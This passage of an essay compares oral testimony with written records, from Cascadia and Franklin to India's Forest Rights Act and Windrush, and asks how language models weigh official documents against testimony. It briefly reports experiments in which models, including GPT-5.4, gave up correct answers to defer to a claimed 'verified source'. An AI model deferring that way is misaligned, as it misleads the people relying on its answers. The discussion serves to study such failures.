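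Nookmis gave his account shortly after an Alaskan earthquake had sent a tsunami to the same coast, which may have influenced the telling. But neither he nor the other eight storytellers could have taken the date from scientists, who worked it out only in the 1990s. The date in Nookmis's account was nearly lost because the published translation was too garbled to show it. His grandson Robert Dennis, a co-author of the study, recovered it from the original recording.

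Many of the other stories are undated and describe a battle between two supernatural beings, Thunderbird and Whale. In some, the ground shakes and water surges during the battle. According to Hakai Magazine, two geologists, Heaton and Snavely, read a Makah story as history and found that it fitted the geology of Cape Flattery. They published in 1985, before anyone had dated the earthquake. The Thunderbird and Whale imagery is harder to tie to one event, because artefacts showing the two beings are much older than 1700 and the coast has had at least seven such earthquakes in 3,500 years.

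### What the Inuit said about Franklin's ships

Sir John Franklin left England in 1845 with two Royal Navy ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to look for the North-West Passage. None of the 129 men who sailed into the Arctic came back. In 1854 John Rae, a surveyor for the Hudson's Bay Company, met Inuit who said that white men had starved to death while travelling south, and that some had eaten the dead. They sold him silverware that had belonged to the officers.

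Charles Dickens attacked this account in his magazine *Household Words*. He called every "savage" "covetous, treacherous, and cruel" at heart and suggested that the Inuit might have killed the sailors. His attack is close to a textbook case of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, but he also fairly objected that Rae's informants had not seen the bodies themselves and that Rae had questioned them through an interpreter.

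In 1997 Anne Keenleyside and colleagues reported that 92 bones from a site on King William Island had cut marks in a pattern consistent with people removing the flesh. This finding supported the oral accounts of cannibalism.

Inuit testimony also helped searchers find the ships. In the 1860s and 1870s, Inuit told the American explorers Charles Francis Hall and Frederick Schwatka that a ship had sunk near Utjulik, off the Adelaide Peninsula, well south of where the crews had abandoned both vessels. Searchers led by Parks Canada found *Erebus* in that area in September 2014. The testimony identified only a region, so they still needed sonar and several summers of searching. Searchers found *Terror* two years later in Terror Bay, after Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk from Gjoa Haven, told a search crew that he had once seen a pole sticking out of the ice there. Kogvik was describing something he had seen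 himself, so his account was oral testimony rather than oral tradition.

Some details of the Inuit accounts did not match other evidence. In 1859 Inuit told another search party that ice had crushed one of the ships, but the hull of *Terror* is largely intact. Rae's informants placed the sailors' march four winters before 1854, in 1850, whereas the officers wrote in a note left on King William Island that they had abandoned the ships in April 1848. Some historians think that a few men lived on until 1850, so the Inuit date may be right. The officers' note misdates the expedition's winter at Beechey Island to 1846–7, although the sailors' headstones there show that it was a year earlier.

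### Stories of a rising sea

Inuit had passed on accounts of Franklin's men for about 165 years when searchers found *Erebus*. Nunn and Reid (2015), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, argue that Aboriginal stories preserve memories more than forty times as old. They collected stories from 21 places around Australia in which the sea covers land where people used to live, walk or hunt. The sea reached about its present level there about 7,000 years ago, after the ice sheets melted, so a true memory of that rise would have to be at least that old. Scholars have usually estimated that the memory of a particular event can last no more than 500 to 800 years.

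A story about Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, shows how the dating works. In it, the two wives of an ancestral figure called Ngurunduri run away from him and are crossing to the island on foot when he raises the sea and drowns them. The strait is now more than 30 metres deep. Nunn and Reid estimated that people could have waded across if the sea were 32 metres lower than today, and walked across on dry land if it were 35 metres lower. Using a published reconstruction of Australian sea levels, they found that the sea was last at those heights between 10,080 and 10,950 years ago.

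In this way, they dated the stories from 19 of the places to between about 7,250 and 13,300 years ago. They classed the other two as recent, because shifting sand or a broken beach barrier could explain them. The date for Port Phillip Bay, beside Melbourne, is also doubtful. Aboriginal people told settlers that the bay had once been a "kangaroo ground", and geologists believe it dried out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, long after the sea first filled it.

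Dating a story by the depth of the seabed, as was done in Australia, cannot show that the story is a memory. If somebody had seen an island close to shore and invented a tale of how it broke away, the same calculation would have dated that tale to several thousand years ago. In Cascadia, one date came from the storytellers' generations and another from trees, so the two could have disagreed.

Nunn and Reid recognise this danger. They mention Aboriginal stories that link falling meteors to craters formed hundreds of thousands of years ago, before anyone lived in Australia. Their main reply is that the stories of rising seas come from almost every part of the coast, that each fits its local geography, and that they know of none in which the sea falls and exposes land. That is some evidence of memory, but people on any coast with islands and shallow straits might invent such stories.

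The historian David Henige (2009), in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe*, complains that a scholar who found a flood theme around Melbourne compelling never considered Noah's flood as its source, although missionaries who translated the Bible into Aboriginal languages usually began with Genesis. All 21 groups of stories were written down after Europeans arrived in 1788. Nunn and Reid have a good reply, that Noah's flood recedes but the sea in the Australian stories does not.

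Time is a bigger difficulty. If a story has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a key detail each time one generation passes it to the next, the detail has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 11 generations, roughly the time from the Cascadia earthquake to Nookmis's recording. Its chance of surviving 280 generations, or 7,000 years, is 6 per cent. If the chance at each step is 99.9 per cent, the figure for 280 generations rises to 76 per cent. So the claim depends on extremely careful teaching. Nunn and Reid describe a practice that might provide it, in which a man teaches his son the stories of their country and the man's sister's children judge whether the son has learned them properly. They also warn against assuming that people did this thousands of years ago.

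### Lowie's blanket rejection

In 1915 the American anthropologist Robert Lowie denied that oral traditions had "any historical value whatsoever under any conditions whatsoever". He was answering two colleagues, John Swanton and Roland Dixon, who had used Native American migration legends to reconstruct the movements of tribes. Richard Dorson's survey *The Debate over the Trustworthiness of Oral Traditional History* sets out Lowie's reasons.

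Lowie argued that people do not reliably remember what a historian would consider important. The Lemhi Shoshoni met the explorers Lewis and Clark in 1805, but Lowie found no memory of the visit among them, only a myth in which the father of the Indians meets Iron-Man, the father of the whites. The Nez Perce were seriously wrong about how they got horses. Lowie also pointed out that a legend about the direction a tribe came from has one chance in four of being right by luck. In likelihood-ratio terms, a correct direction is at most four times as probable from a true memory as from a random guess. Many believable stories of wars and quarrels turned up in tribe after tribe, which suggested that they were folklore that had spread between them, not accounts of local events.

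These are good reasons to doubt particular traditions, but not to reject all of them "under any conditions", as Lowie did. Swanton replied that where he could check a tradition, other evidence confirmed it nine times out of ten. Alexander Goldenweiser asked whether a court should throw out a woman's account of a streetcar accident because she believes in ghosts. Whether to trust Oren about goat pens is much the same question. Later evidence also contradicted Lowie. At Yakutat in Alaska, people said that a glacier had retreated because somebody threw a dead dog into a crevasse. In 1958 Frederica de Laguna reported that radiocarbon dates from wood put a retreat there at about 1400. The tradition was therefore right that the glacier had retreated, though a geologist would reject its explanation.

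### When a tradition comes out of a book

Henige's best-known objection applies even to traditions that are right. In *The Problem of Feedback in Oral Tradition* (1973), he studied four chiefdoms on the Fante coast of what is now Ghana. Under British rule, chiefs there argued constantly over land, rank and succession, and a long list of past kings was useful evidence. In 1917 one chief told the colonial government that Komenda ranked above a rival because it had had thirteen kings and the rival only three. Many Fante could read, and they had plenty of old books about the coast to borrow from.

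The town of Elmina added a king to its history in this way. Portuguese writers had described a local ruler called Caramansa, and English historians later called him a king. A resident who wrote at length about Elmina's origins in 1903 seems not to have known of him. By the 1930s the town's lists of kings included him as Kwamina Ansa, and witnesses named him at an official inquiry.

Henige calls this process feedback. Its effect on evidence is easy to miss because a borrowed tradition can be accurate. Komenda's account of its beginnings, compiled largely from printed books, gave roughly the right date because one of those books was by a Dutchman who had been there in the 1690s. A researcher who compared the account with his book would find a match, but it wouldn't be independent evidence because the account drew on the book. British officials also accepted some of the invented versions, which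 became the orthodox history. A language model that found the same king in a colonial report and an elder's interview might count them as two independent sources when both came from the same one.

Henige says that the Fante went further than most peoples in this respect but were otherwise typical. *Literacy's Feedback on Historical Analysis Revisited* (Doortmont, Hanson and colleagues, 2011) introduces later work with similar findings. In the Gambia, accounts of Kunta Kinte have kept growing since Alex Haley's novel *Roots* made him famous, and a historian's published criticism of the story has had no effect on them. Doortmont and colleagues also summarise research by Bayo Holsey, who adds that the written sources were also produced for political purposes.

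Dates and long genealogies are the least reliable parts of oral traditions. Two traditions from the Polynesian islands of Mangaia and Rarotonga treat people from the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries as contemporaries. The Māori scholar Te Rangi Hiroa (Peter Buck) argued that the Mangaians had dropped two centuries of Rarotongan domination from their history because they found it humiliating.

Jan Vansina, a historian of Africa and a leading defender of oral sources, described a similar gap as normal. People usually know a lot about the last three generations or so, and they have rich accounts of how the world and their people began. For the period in between, they offer a name or two, or nothing. Vansina called this the "floating gap" because it moves forward as each generation dies. A genealogy that seems to run unbroken from the founder to the present chief may therefore be missing generations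 in the middle.

Vansina (1978), in *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)*, concedes much of what the sceptics say. Traditions are selective, often political, and lack absolute dates. They seldom include quantities, and they may present a slow change, such as the development of maize, as a single event. Most cover only the past couple of centuries. But Vansina replies that written sources are selective too, and that historians still use *Beowulf* even though its date is uncertain. On this account, the Cascadia traditions are near the limit of how far back a tradition can be expected to reach, and the Australian stories are far beyond it.

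### Nobody counts the misses

Ludwin and colleagues chose their 40 stories from more than three times as many, partly because the stories were clear and described things that happen in very large earthquakes. Choosing stories this way makes sense for studying an earthquake, but it is a poor way to learn how often traditions are right. Henige cites *Myth and Geology*, a 2007 collection in which all 25 essays try to connect a myth with a real geological event. Researchers who look for such a connection and find none rarely write about it.

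The effect can be large. If 300 flood stories preserved no memory of a real flood, but each had a one-in-ten chance of resembling something in the nearby geology, about thirty would match by chance, and an author could fill a book with them. Swanton's nine out of ten is one of the few success rates anyone has offered, and it was an advocate's own tally of the cases he could check. Lowie had the opposite interest and collected failures. As much as 95 per cent of the oral traditions in the Cascadia region may also have disappeared before anyone wrote them down.

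For a fair test, researchers would start by listing eruptions, earthquakes and floods dated from physical evidence. They would choose some at random and record what every nearby community remembers, including communities that remember nothing. They would need to count missing stories separately from false ones, since the Shoshoni who had no story about Lewis and Clark had forgotten an event without saying anything false about it.

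### A census that misses some people more than others

Official records have the advantage that states sometimes measure their mistakes. After each census, the US Census Bureau interviews a separate sample of households and looks for the same people in the census returns. In outline, the calculation is:

estimated population = people in the census × people in the survey ÷ people found in both

If the census counts 900 people in a district and the survey finds 500, of whom 450 are also in the census, the census counted nine in ten of the people surveyed. The estimated population is 900 × 500 ÷ 450, or 1,000.

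The US Census Bureau estimated in 2022 that the 2020 census had undercounted the national population by 0.24 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from no error. But the census missed a net 5.64 per cent of American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations, 4.99 per cent of Hispanic people and 3.30 per cent of Black people. It overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64 per cent. The net undercount on reservations was also high in 2010, at 4.88 per cent. The real gaps may be wider, because people who avoid a census taker may well avoid the survey used to make these estimates.

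A model would be right to trust the census for the national population, but it has less reason to trust it for the number of people on a reservation, where the census is known to undercount. Even so, a 6 per cent error is small compared with the uncertainty in most oral estimates of a population, and the bureau could find it only because it had kept written returns.

### What speech keeps and what paper keeps

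The cases are too few and too carefully chosen to give an error rate for any kind of claim, but they show a rough pattern.

| Kind of claim | Oral accounts | Written records |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Often good: Inuit named the area where *Erebus* sank | Good where somebody surveyed the ground |
| Striking event | Often good for two or three centuries, as in Cascadia | Good only where someone was writing: the Japanese recorded the wave but not the ruined villages |
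| Use of land | Probably good within living memory, when many people took part | Often missing, because surveyors left out uses that did not affect tax |
| Date | Weak: the nine Cascadia ranges average 176 years in width | Usually good, with slips such as the winter at Beechey Island |
| Number | Weak: traditions seldom include quantities | Good for totals, worse for groups that officials reach poorly |
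| Long genealogy | Weak: the middle drops out and rivals add kings | Mixed: officials may have written down an invented list |

Land use leaves the least physical evidence, since picking fruit or grazing animals produces few datable traces. The main reason to trust oral accounts of it is that neighbours would notice a false claim about who farmed a hillside last year. That check is weaker once the neighbours have died or if they have a stake in the answer.

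At Rumah Jeffery the law makes matters harder for the villagers. They know best where their families farmed, and the period in question is only one or two lifetimes ago, well within the range in which oral accounts do well. But Sarawak's 1958 cut-off for customary rights means that they must also show when the land was farmed. An elder might not know what year a grandparent cleared a field but could well know that it was before the Japanese occupied Sarawak in 1941, which would be enough to place it before the cut-off.

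## Claiming rights without papers in India and Britain

Like the villagers of Rumah Jeffery, many people have a right to land, or to live in a country, that they cannot prove with a document. More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, compared with just over 1 billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half of them are children whose births nobody registered. Adults often need one document to get another. In the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, an earlier round of the same work, the most common reason adults in low-income countries gave for having no ID was the documents required to get one (46 per cent). At least 90 of the 175 countries studied require a birth certificate from everyone who registers, though at least 60 offer another route to people who lack the usual papers.

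The gap is larger for land. The Rights and Resources Initiative's *Who Owns the World's Land?* estimates that in 2020 communities held at least half of the world's land by custom but legally owned just over 11 per cent. *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives lower figures: 42 per cent held by custom and 8 per cent with clear ownership rights. The gap is wide in both sources, although only the Rights and Resources Initiative campaigns for community land rights. In sub-Saharan Africa, FAO puts customary land at 73 per cent and formally recognised customary land at 1 per cent.

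In *Running Out of Time*, the Rights and Resources Initiative reports that communities owned or had some legal rights to 16.3 per cent of the forest in 61 countries in 2025, up from 13.7 per cent in 2017. In 15 of the countries, the increase came from better data on rights that already existed, not from new recognition.

### Two kinds of evidence

India's *Scheduled Tribes and Other Traditional Forest Dwellers (Recognition of Forest Rights) Act* (2006) is for people who have lived in forests for generations "but whose rights could not be recorded". It attributes this to the way colonial and later governments consolidated the state forests. A family can claim up to four hectares of the forest land it lives on and farms, which it may pass on but not sell. A village can claim shared rights, such as grazing, fishing and managing a forest it has traditionally protected.

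To claim rights under the Act, members of the Scheduled Tribes, communities that India lists for special protection under its constitution, must have occupied the forest land before 13 December 2005 and must depend on the forest for their livelihood. Other claimants must also show that they or their community had lived mainly in forests for three generations before that date. The Act counts a generation as 25 years, so this means since December 1930.

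The process starts in the village assembly, which consists of all the village's adults. It elects a committee of 10 to 15 people, who visit the land, hear witnesses and draw a map. The assembly then votes on each claim and sends it to a sub-divisional committee of officials and elected local representatives. A similar district committee makes the final decision. Nobody may evict forest dwellers from land they occupy until this process is complete.

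The Ministry of Tribal Affairs' *Scheduled Tribes and Other Traditional Forest Dwellers (Recognition of Forest Rights) Rules* (2008, amended 2012) list the evidence that can support a claim, and each claim needs at least two items from the list. It includes official records such as censuses, maps, voter cards and court orders. It also includes houses, field banks and small dams, old wells, burial grounds, a genealogy that leads back to someone in an earlier land record, and statements by elders who are not claimants. An elder's statement and a burial ground are therefore enough to file a claim. Canadian judges have had to decide for themselves whether to hear evidence like this, whereas the Indian rules explicitly allow it.

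The rules also bar the committees above the village from insisting on any particular form of document. These committees may not reject a claim solely because of an official list of "encroachers" or a receipt for a forest fine, or because no such record exists. Satellite images may add to other evidence but not replace it.

The process still involves some paperwork. Somebody has to write down the elder's statement, and members of a Scheduled Tribe are asked to attach a certificate of their status to the form for individual claims. Two pieces of evidence do not guarantee a title, because the committees still have to judge whether the claim is true.

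The 75-year test is hard to meet by testimony alone. An elder would have to be over a hundred to remember 1930, so any statement about that time must rely on what parents and grandparents said. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs (2015) interprets the test generously in its answers to common questions. Claimants need not have farmed the same plot, or even lived in the same village, for 75 years, and if the community proves its history, individual members do not have to prove their own. The ministry adds that states had been rejecting claims for lack of evidence that a family had occupied its land for three generations, although the Act does not require such occupation.

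### A third of claims rejected

By 30 June 2026, people and villages had filed 5,401,561 claims, according to government figures given to parliament and reported in Kashmir Life's *Only 6,020 Titles Distributed Against 46,090 FRA Claims in Jammu Kashmir* (2026). About 47 per cent had led to a title, officials had rejected 34 per cent, and 19 per cent were pending. The latest breakdown by state, in the Ministry of Tribal Affairs' *Claims under FRA, 2006* (2026), runs to the end of 2025 and shows that five of the larger states differ widely.

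| State | Claims | Titles (%) | Rejected (%) | Pending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhattisgarh | 947,479 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 0.7 |
| Odisha | 769,643 | 61.5 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Telangana | 655,249 | 35.3 | 14.4 | 50.3 |
| Karnataka | 295,176 | 5.7 | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| Gujarat | 190,242 | 54.4 | 1.2 | 44.4 |
| All India | 5,192,219 | 49.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |

It's hard to believe that claimants in Karnataka are almost five times as likely as those in Odisha to have no valid claim. Karnataka may have more claimants who are outside the Scheduled Tribes and so face the 75-year test, but the table does not separate the two groups. It also gives no reasons for rejection, so it does not show how many claims failed for lack of papers and how many were false.

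The figures also have problems. The national total of rejected claims fell by about 77,000 between December and June, although rejections should not normally disappear. In Jammu and Kashmir, the ministry listed 39,924 claims as rejected and 146 as pending in December, but Kashmir Life gives 39,924 as pending in June. Either officials reopened every rejected claim or someone copied the wrong column. The ministry seems to know that its data need work. IANS's *Tribal Affairs Ministry says 25 lakh titles distributed under Forest Rights Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the ministry named reconciling the data and reviewing rejected claims as priorities.

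Better evidence about papers comes from Gujarat, where claimants went to court because officials were relying on records. In the *Judgement in the Forest Rights Act case Gujarat* (2013), the petitioners asked the High Court to make officials consider all the evidence the rules allow, including physical evidence. According to the Ministry of Tribal Affairs, the court held that insisting on any particular form of document was illegal. Gujarat now reports no rejected individual claims, but more than 84,000 are pending. A family with a pending claim cannot lawfully be evicted, but it has no title.

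In 2015 the ministry told committees throughout India to re-examine claims that had failed for insufficient evidence, and to give villages forest and revenue maps. Complaints have continued. *A mindless denial* (Nitnaware, 2026) reports that the Allahabad High Court quashed a district committee's rejection of claims by the Tharu, a tribe living around the Dudhwa tiger reserve, and faulted officials for ignoring the purpose of the Act. A claimant who loses before a district committee can usually turn only to a high court, which *Why India needs a forest tribunal* (Dutta, 2026) describes as distant and unaffordable for most forest dwellers.

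Official records can also mislead when officials use them to help claimants. Several states have used the censuses of 2001 and 2011 to estimate how much forest villages could claim. In Down To Earth's *Nearly 48,000 rejected community forest rights claims show FRA implementation failures* (2026), the researcher Manohar Chouhan objects that the census does not assign reserve forest to any village, so a village that depends on a large reserve might have almost no forest in the census. Chouhan proposes using better official sources, the forest and revenue records, rather than oral history, but most states have not properly surveyed those records.

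### The worry about false claims

A law that accepts an elder's word as evidence gives people a reason to clear forest and then find an elder who will support their claim. Wildlife First and other conservation groups made this argument to India's Supreme Court in a case that began in 2008, saying that the Act rewarded recent encroachers and broke up the habitat of tigers and other animals. In February 2019 the court ordered states to evict people whose claims had failed, which could have affected more than a million households. Two weeks later it suspended the order at the central government's request and told the states to explain how they had decided to reject the claims.

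The groups' worry is reasonable, because villagers may be reluctant to vote against a neighbour's claim and the assembly gains if the village gets more land. The rules contain some protection. A committee member who is also a claimant must stay out of the decision on that claim, forest officials are entitled to attend the site visit, and any state agency can appeal. If officials miss the first visit and object later, the village must check the claim again, but if they also miss the second visit, the assembly's findings from the site are final.

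Satellite images could settle some of these disputes, since a dated image is hard to fake. If an image from late 2005 shows unbroken old forest where a family says it was growing rice, the family needs to explain the discrepancy. But families also graze animals and gather fruit under trees, and the rules count fallow fields as part of a farm, even though a field left fallow for several years can look like forest from above. An image also doesn't show who farmed the land. Treating it as one piece of evidence, as the rules require, seems about right.

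The Supreme Court is still dealing with the conflict. On 29 May 2026 it ordered a timetable for evictions, rehabilitation and forest restoration in the Agasthyamalai hills of southern India. People living or farming in the nearby Megamalai region then cited the Forest Rights Act, and in November a bench led by Nath heard part of their case in *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* (2026).

### Britain's missing papers

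In June 1948 the ship *Empire Windrush* brought several hundred people from the Caribbean to England. The "Windrush generation" now means those who came to Britain from Commonwealth countries before 1973, many of them as children travelling on a relative's passport. The Immigration Act 1971, which took effect on 1 January 1973, let those who had already settled stay permanently. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave them no document proving this right and kept no list of them.

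For decades this rarely mattered. Then a series of laws, above all the Immigration Acts of 2014 and 2016, made employers, landlords, banks and public services check people's immigration status. The government called the policy the "hostile environment" and aimed it at people living in Britain illegally, but it also affected people who had gone to school there and paid tax for forty years. Some lost jobs or homes, and some could not get hospital treatment. The Home Office later searched its files on Caribbean cases and found that it had detained or removed 164 people even though they had probably arrived before 1973.

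People who asked the Home Office to confirm their status commonly had to produce at least one official document, and sometimes as many as four, for every year they had lived in Britain. Few people keep payslips from the 1970s, and many schools, surgeries and employers had thrown their files away. Paulette Wilson came from Jamaica in 1968, aged 10, and the state had a record of her 34 years of national insurance contributions. Officials still detained her for a week in October 2017 and prepared to deport her. In 2018 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reviewed the files of Wilson and another detainee, Anthony Bryan, and concluded that the Home Office had wrongly detained both, although it already had evidence of their long residence.

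The department had destroyed some of the evidence itself. In 2010 it disposed of thousands of landing cards that recorded arrivals in the 1950s and 1960s, as Amelia Gentleman reported in the *Guardian* in April 2018. Former staff said they had used the cards to check when people came. The Home Office replied, correctly, that a card showed the date of arrival but not continued residence. It had some reason to ask about later years, because people could generally lose the right to stay by living abroad for more than two years. But a card from 1964 would have proved that someone arrived before 1973, and a person who came as a small child might have had no other proof.

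The government asked Wendy Williams, an inspector of constabulary, to investigate, and she published the *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* in March 2020. She found that what happened was "foreseeable and avoidable", that ministers and officials had ignored warnings, and that the people affected had no reason to doubt their status. She attributed the failure partly to the Home Office forgetting the history of its own laws. She also found an "institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness" about race and the Windrush generation, which fitted some elements of the definition of institutional racism. One of her 30 recommendations was that the department teach its staff Britain's colonial history.

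A caseworker who knew that history would have treated missing papers as almost no evidence either way, because the state had issued none in 1973 and people with the right to stay were about as likely to lack them as people without it. After the scandal broke, the Home Office set up a scheme under which caseworkers search tax and benefit records themselves and decide whether a person's account is more likely than not to be true.

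### The rule and the demand

An adviser misstates the law by telling an Indian forest dweller that a claim needs a title deed. The published rules accept an elder's statement and a burial ground as evidence. Officials may well demand a deed anyway, but they break the rules by doing so.

In Britain before 2018, an adviser could have described the Home Office's demands correctly and still done harm. The right to be in the country was in the 1971 Act, but the state had never created the document that would have proved it. The Act put the burden of proof on the person claiming the right, but it did not require a document for each year, as the Home Office did in practice. The law did require listed documents for checks by landlords and employers, so a lawful resident without them could properly fail. Many people who could not pass these checks still had the right to be in Britain.

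Legibility bias would therefore look different in the two countries. In India, a model that gave too much weight to land registers could fail a claimant, while one that gave proper weight to the written law would help. In Britain, a model that relied on the government's guidance on documents could have treated poor record-keeping as evidence that a person lacked the right. It should instead have distinguished having a right from being able to prove it, and suggested asking the tax authority for a record of contributions.

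### What tests of models cover

Nobody appears to have published a test of how language models advise people without documents on land, immigration status or asylum. The closest work tests legal reasoning more generally. For *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic scenarios about the right to water and had human rights lawyers and practitioners check them. Models had to identify the issue, recall the relevant rule, apply it and propose a remedy. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3, all since superseded, scored around 50 to 57 per cent overall. On the questions with fixed answers, they were worst at detecting violations of obligations.

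That result is a reason for caution about models' advice on rights, but it is weak evidence about how they treat documents. A model could miss a violation because it relies on the government's account, or because it lacks information about the treaty. Thais and colleagues' categories of rights-holders include Indigenous people and migrants, so a later version could add claimants with and without papers.

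In *Decolonizing LLMs Through Analysis of Land Treaty Literature and History*, Wisnicki and Wahu-Mũchiri (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 models write essays, a film outline and a regional history about colonial land treaties in Africa. Claude wrote that its ability to present an African perspective was limited. The experiment was about writing history and did not include requests for help with a claim.

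### One question, two answers

In an invented example, a woman in Odisha tells a language model that her family, who belong to a Scheduled Tribe, have grown millet on a hectare of forest land since her grandfather's time. They have no deed, and a forest guard has told them to leave. She asks whether they have any right to stay.

One answer is that land ownership in India depends on a registered deed or an entry in the revenue records, that the state owns land classed as forest, and that she should get a copy of the record from the land office. She already knows the record would show forest, so she might reasonably conclude from this answer that the guard was right. The same advice might be sensible for someone buying a house in a city.

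According to the other answer, she can file a claim with the village assembly if her family was farming the land before 13 December 2005. She can support it with her tribal certificate and two kinds of evidence, perhaps the old field banks and a written statement from an elder who is not a claimant. She would also learn that the law forbids eviction until the committees have decided, that she is entitled to reasons if they refuse, and that she usually has 60 days to challenge a refusal below the district level. The answer includes warnings that officials sometimes demand papers the rules don't require, that Odisha has rejected about a fifth of claims, and that hers should fail if the family cleared the land in 2010.

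The model can give the second answer without believing her, because the village committee will check her claim. The model only has to tell her correctly who decides and on what evidence. This answer also relies more on official sources than the first, since everything useful in it comes from an Act of Parliament and a ministry's rules. A developer who responded to worries about legibility bias by teaching a model to distrust governments could make its advice to her worse.

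Her case would be harder if she pasted in a forest department list that named her family as encroachers. In Kumar and Chopra's experiments, most models gave up correct answers when a "verified source" contradicted them, which suggests that the list might sway a model more than it should. Under the rules, the list cannot be the only reason for refusing her claim.

Legibility bias is hard to measure mainly because researchers need independent evidence of what happened. With questions like hers, they could score each answer against the published rules instead of finding out who farmed the hectare. They could then add the encroacher list, or remove the tribal certificate, and see whether the advice changed only as much as the rules warrant.

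## Rules for how models treat official sources and unwritten testimony

The woman in Odisha would be asking a model whose developer has also written rules about evidence, official bodies and contested subjects. Two of the largest developers publish their rules. Both tell their models to follow the evidence, but their guidance on honesty and contested topics does not cover how to weigh an elder's account against a land register. Probability theory can partly answer that question, and the answer depends heavily on how thorough the register is.

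### Anthropic on official bodies

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. As part of honesty, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, holding each belief only as firmly as the evidence justifies, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

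Anthropic's rule lets Claude disagree with a land office, but it doesn't mean Claude should presume the office is wrong. A model that doubted a careful register as much as a careless one would also be badly calibrated. Legibility bias is a failure of calibration, so the rule already forbids it in principle, but Claude can't learn any particular office's error rate from the rule.

Anthropic makes a similar point about people's dependence on AI. It accepts that people rely on a good doctor or an encyclopaedia without checking, as long as their trust depends on how reliable the source is. That condition would apply equally well to a model's trust in a register.

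In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also says it might give Claude more detailed guidelines on subjects such as how to weight search results that differ in reliability, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the constitution whether Anthropic has told Claude to rank a ministry's website above a village's.

### OpenAI on reliable sources

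OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revises often. The quotations here come from the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the versions and finds the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, though individual sentences may well have changed.

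Under the 2025 text, the model should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Where a topic has several sides, it should describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The passage does not define a reliable source, and its two measures can favour different views. A government department can publicise its version of events far more widely than a village like Rumah Jeffery can. A model that judged acceptance by counting published statements would give the department more space even if the evidence were evenly divided. A better measure of acceptance would be how widely people who have looked into the matter accept each view.

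None of these rules requires models to believe governments. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the approved answer describes the 1989 massacre and explains that China censors discussion of it. The company also writes that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". But historians and journalists have documented the massacre thoroughly, so a model can rely on other published sources to contradict the government. A model asked about the history of a longhouse may have hardly any such sources to use.

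In another example, the same document rejects an answer that gives Paraguay's population as 6,109,644, the 2022 census figure, because it is probably out of date. The approved answer, found by web search, is about 6,972,807 for January 2025, from a website's reworking of United Nations data. A country's population hardly ever grows by 14 per cent in two or three years, so most of the gap must come from a disagreement between the sources. A model that compared only dates would miss this and use the newer figure without checking how it was calculated.

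### A council of elders, and who may give orders

Neither company's guidance on honesty and contested topics mentions oral tradition or an elder's testimony as evidence. The 2025 Spec does mention customary law, in an example about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI approves an answer that explains how jirgas settle disputes under customary law, why many communities value them and why some of their rulings have drawn criticism, and rejects one that says modern courts should probably replace them. The example shows how to describe an institution respectfully, but not whether to accept a jirga's finding about where a boundary runs.

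One of Anthropic's rules could help models describe custom. Claude may explain what a tarot card means because the context makes clear that it isn't vouching for tarot. A model could likewise explain the Iban rule on a departing family's share of the fields without saying whether a court would enforce it. But if the user had asked whether anybody was farming there in 1951, this approach would evade the question, which has an answer outside the custom.

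The Spec ranks the parties to a conversation only by their right to give instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then developers who build products on the model, then the people who use those products. Quoted text and web pages have no authority unless a higher authority grants it. Instructions in a land register that the model finds online therefore have no authority by default, though the register may be excellent evidence. Similarly, a user has the right to instruct the model but may be wrong about who cleared a field.

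The ranking matters if a government runs the chatbot. Under Anthropic's rules, a land department could restrict Claude to questions about registered titles, but it could not have Claude deceive villagers with false information. Claude should therefore not say that only registered titles count in a country whose law also recognises custom. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that developers may override. In ChatGPT itself, however, the model must not let outside developers introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

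Published rules also describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Under the Spec's rule against sycophancy, or flattering agreement, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. The rule does not mention changing an answer to agree with a document. In Kumar and Chopra's experiments, GPT-5.4 resisted its user but deferred to a document. The match between this behaviour and the gap in the rule may be a coincidence, but a rule about undue deference to documents would be an obvious addition.

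### What happened, what the law recognises, and what would be just

"Is this our land?" can be a question about the past, the law or justice, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. At Rumah Jeffery, historical evidence can help establish whether the villagers' forebears farmed the valley before 1958. Whether the villagers now have a right to it depends on Sarawak's Land Code and how courts apply it. They could have farmed there for generations and still lose in court. People who agree about the history and the law may still disagree about whether the state should be able to move a village for a timber company.

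How useful a source is depends on the question. A register may settle who holds legal title, and an elder may know who gathered fruit under the trees, but neither can settle what would be just.

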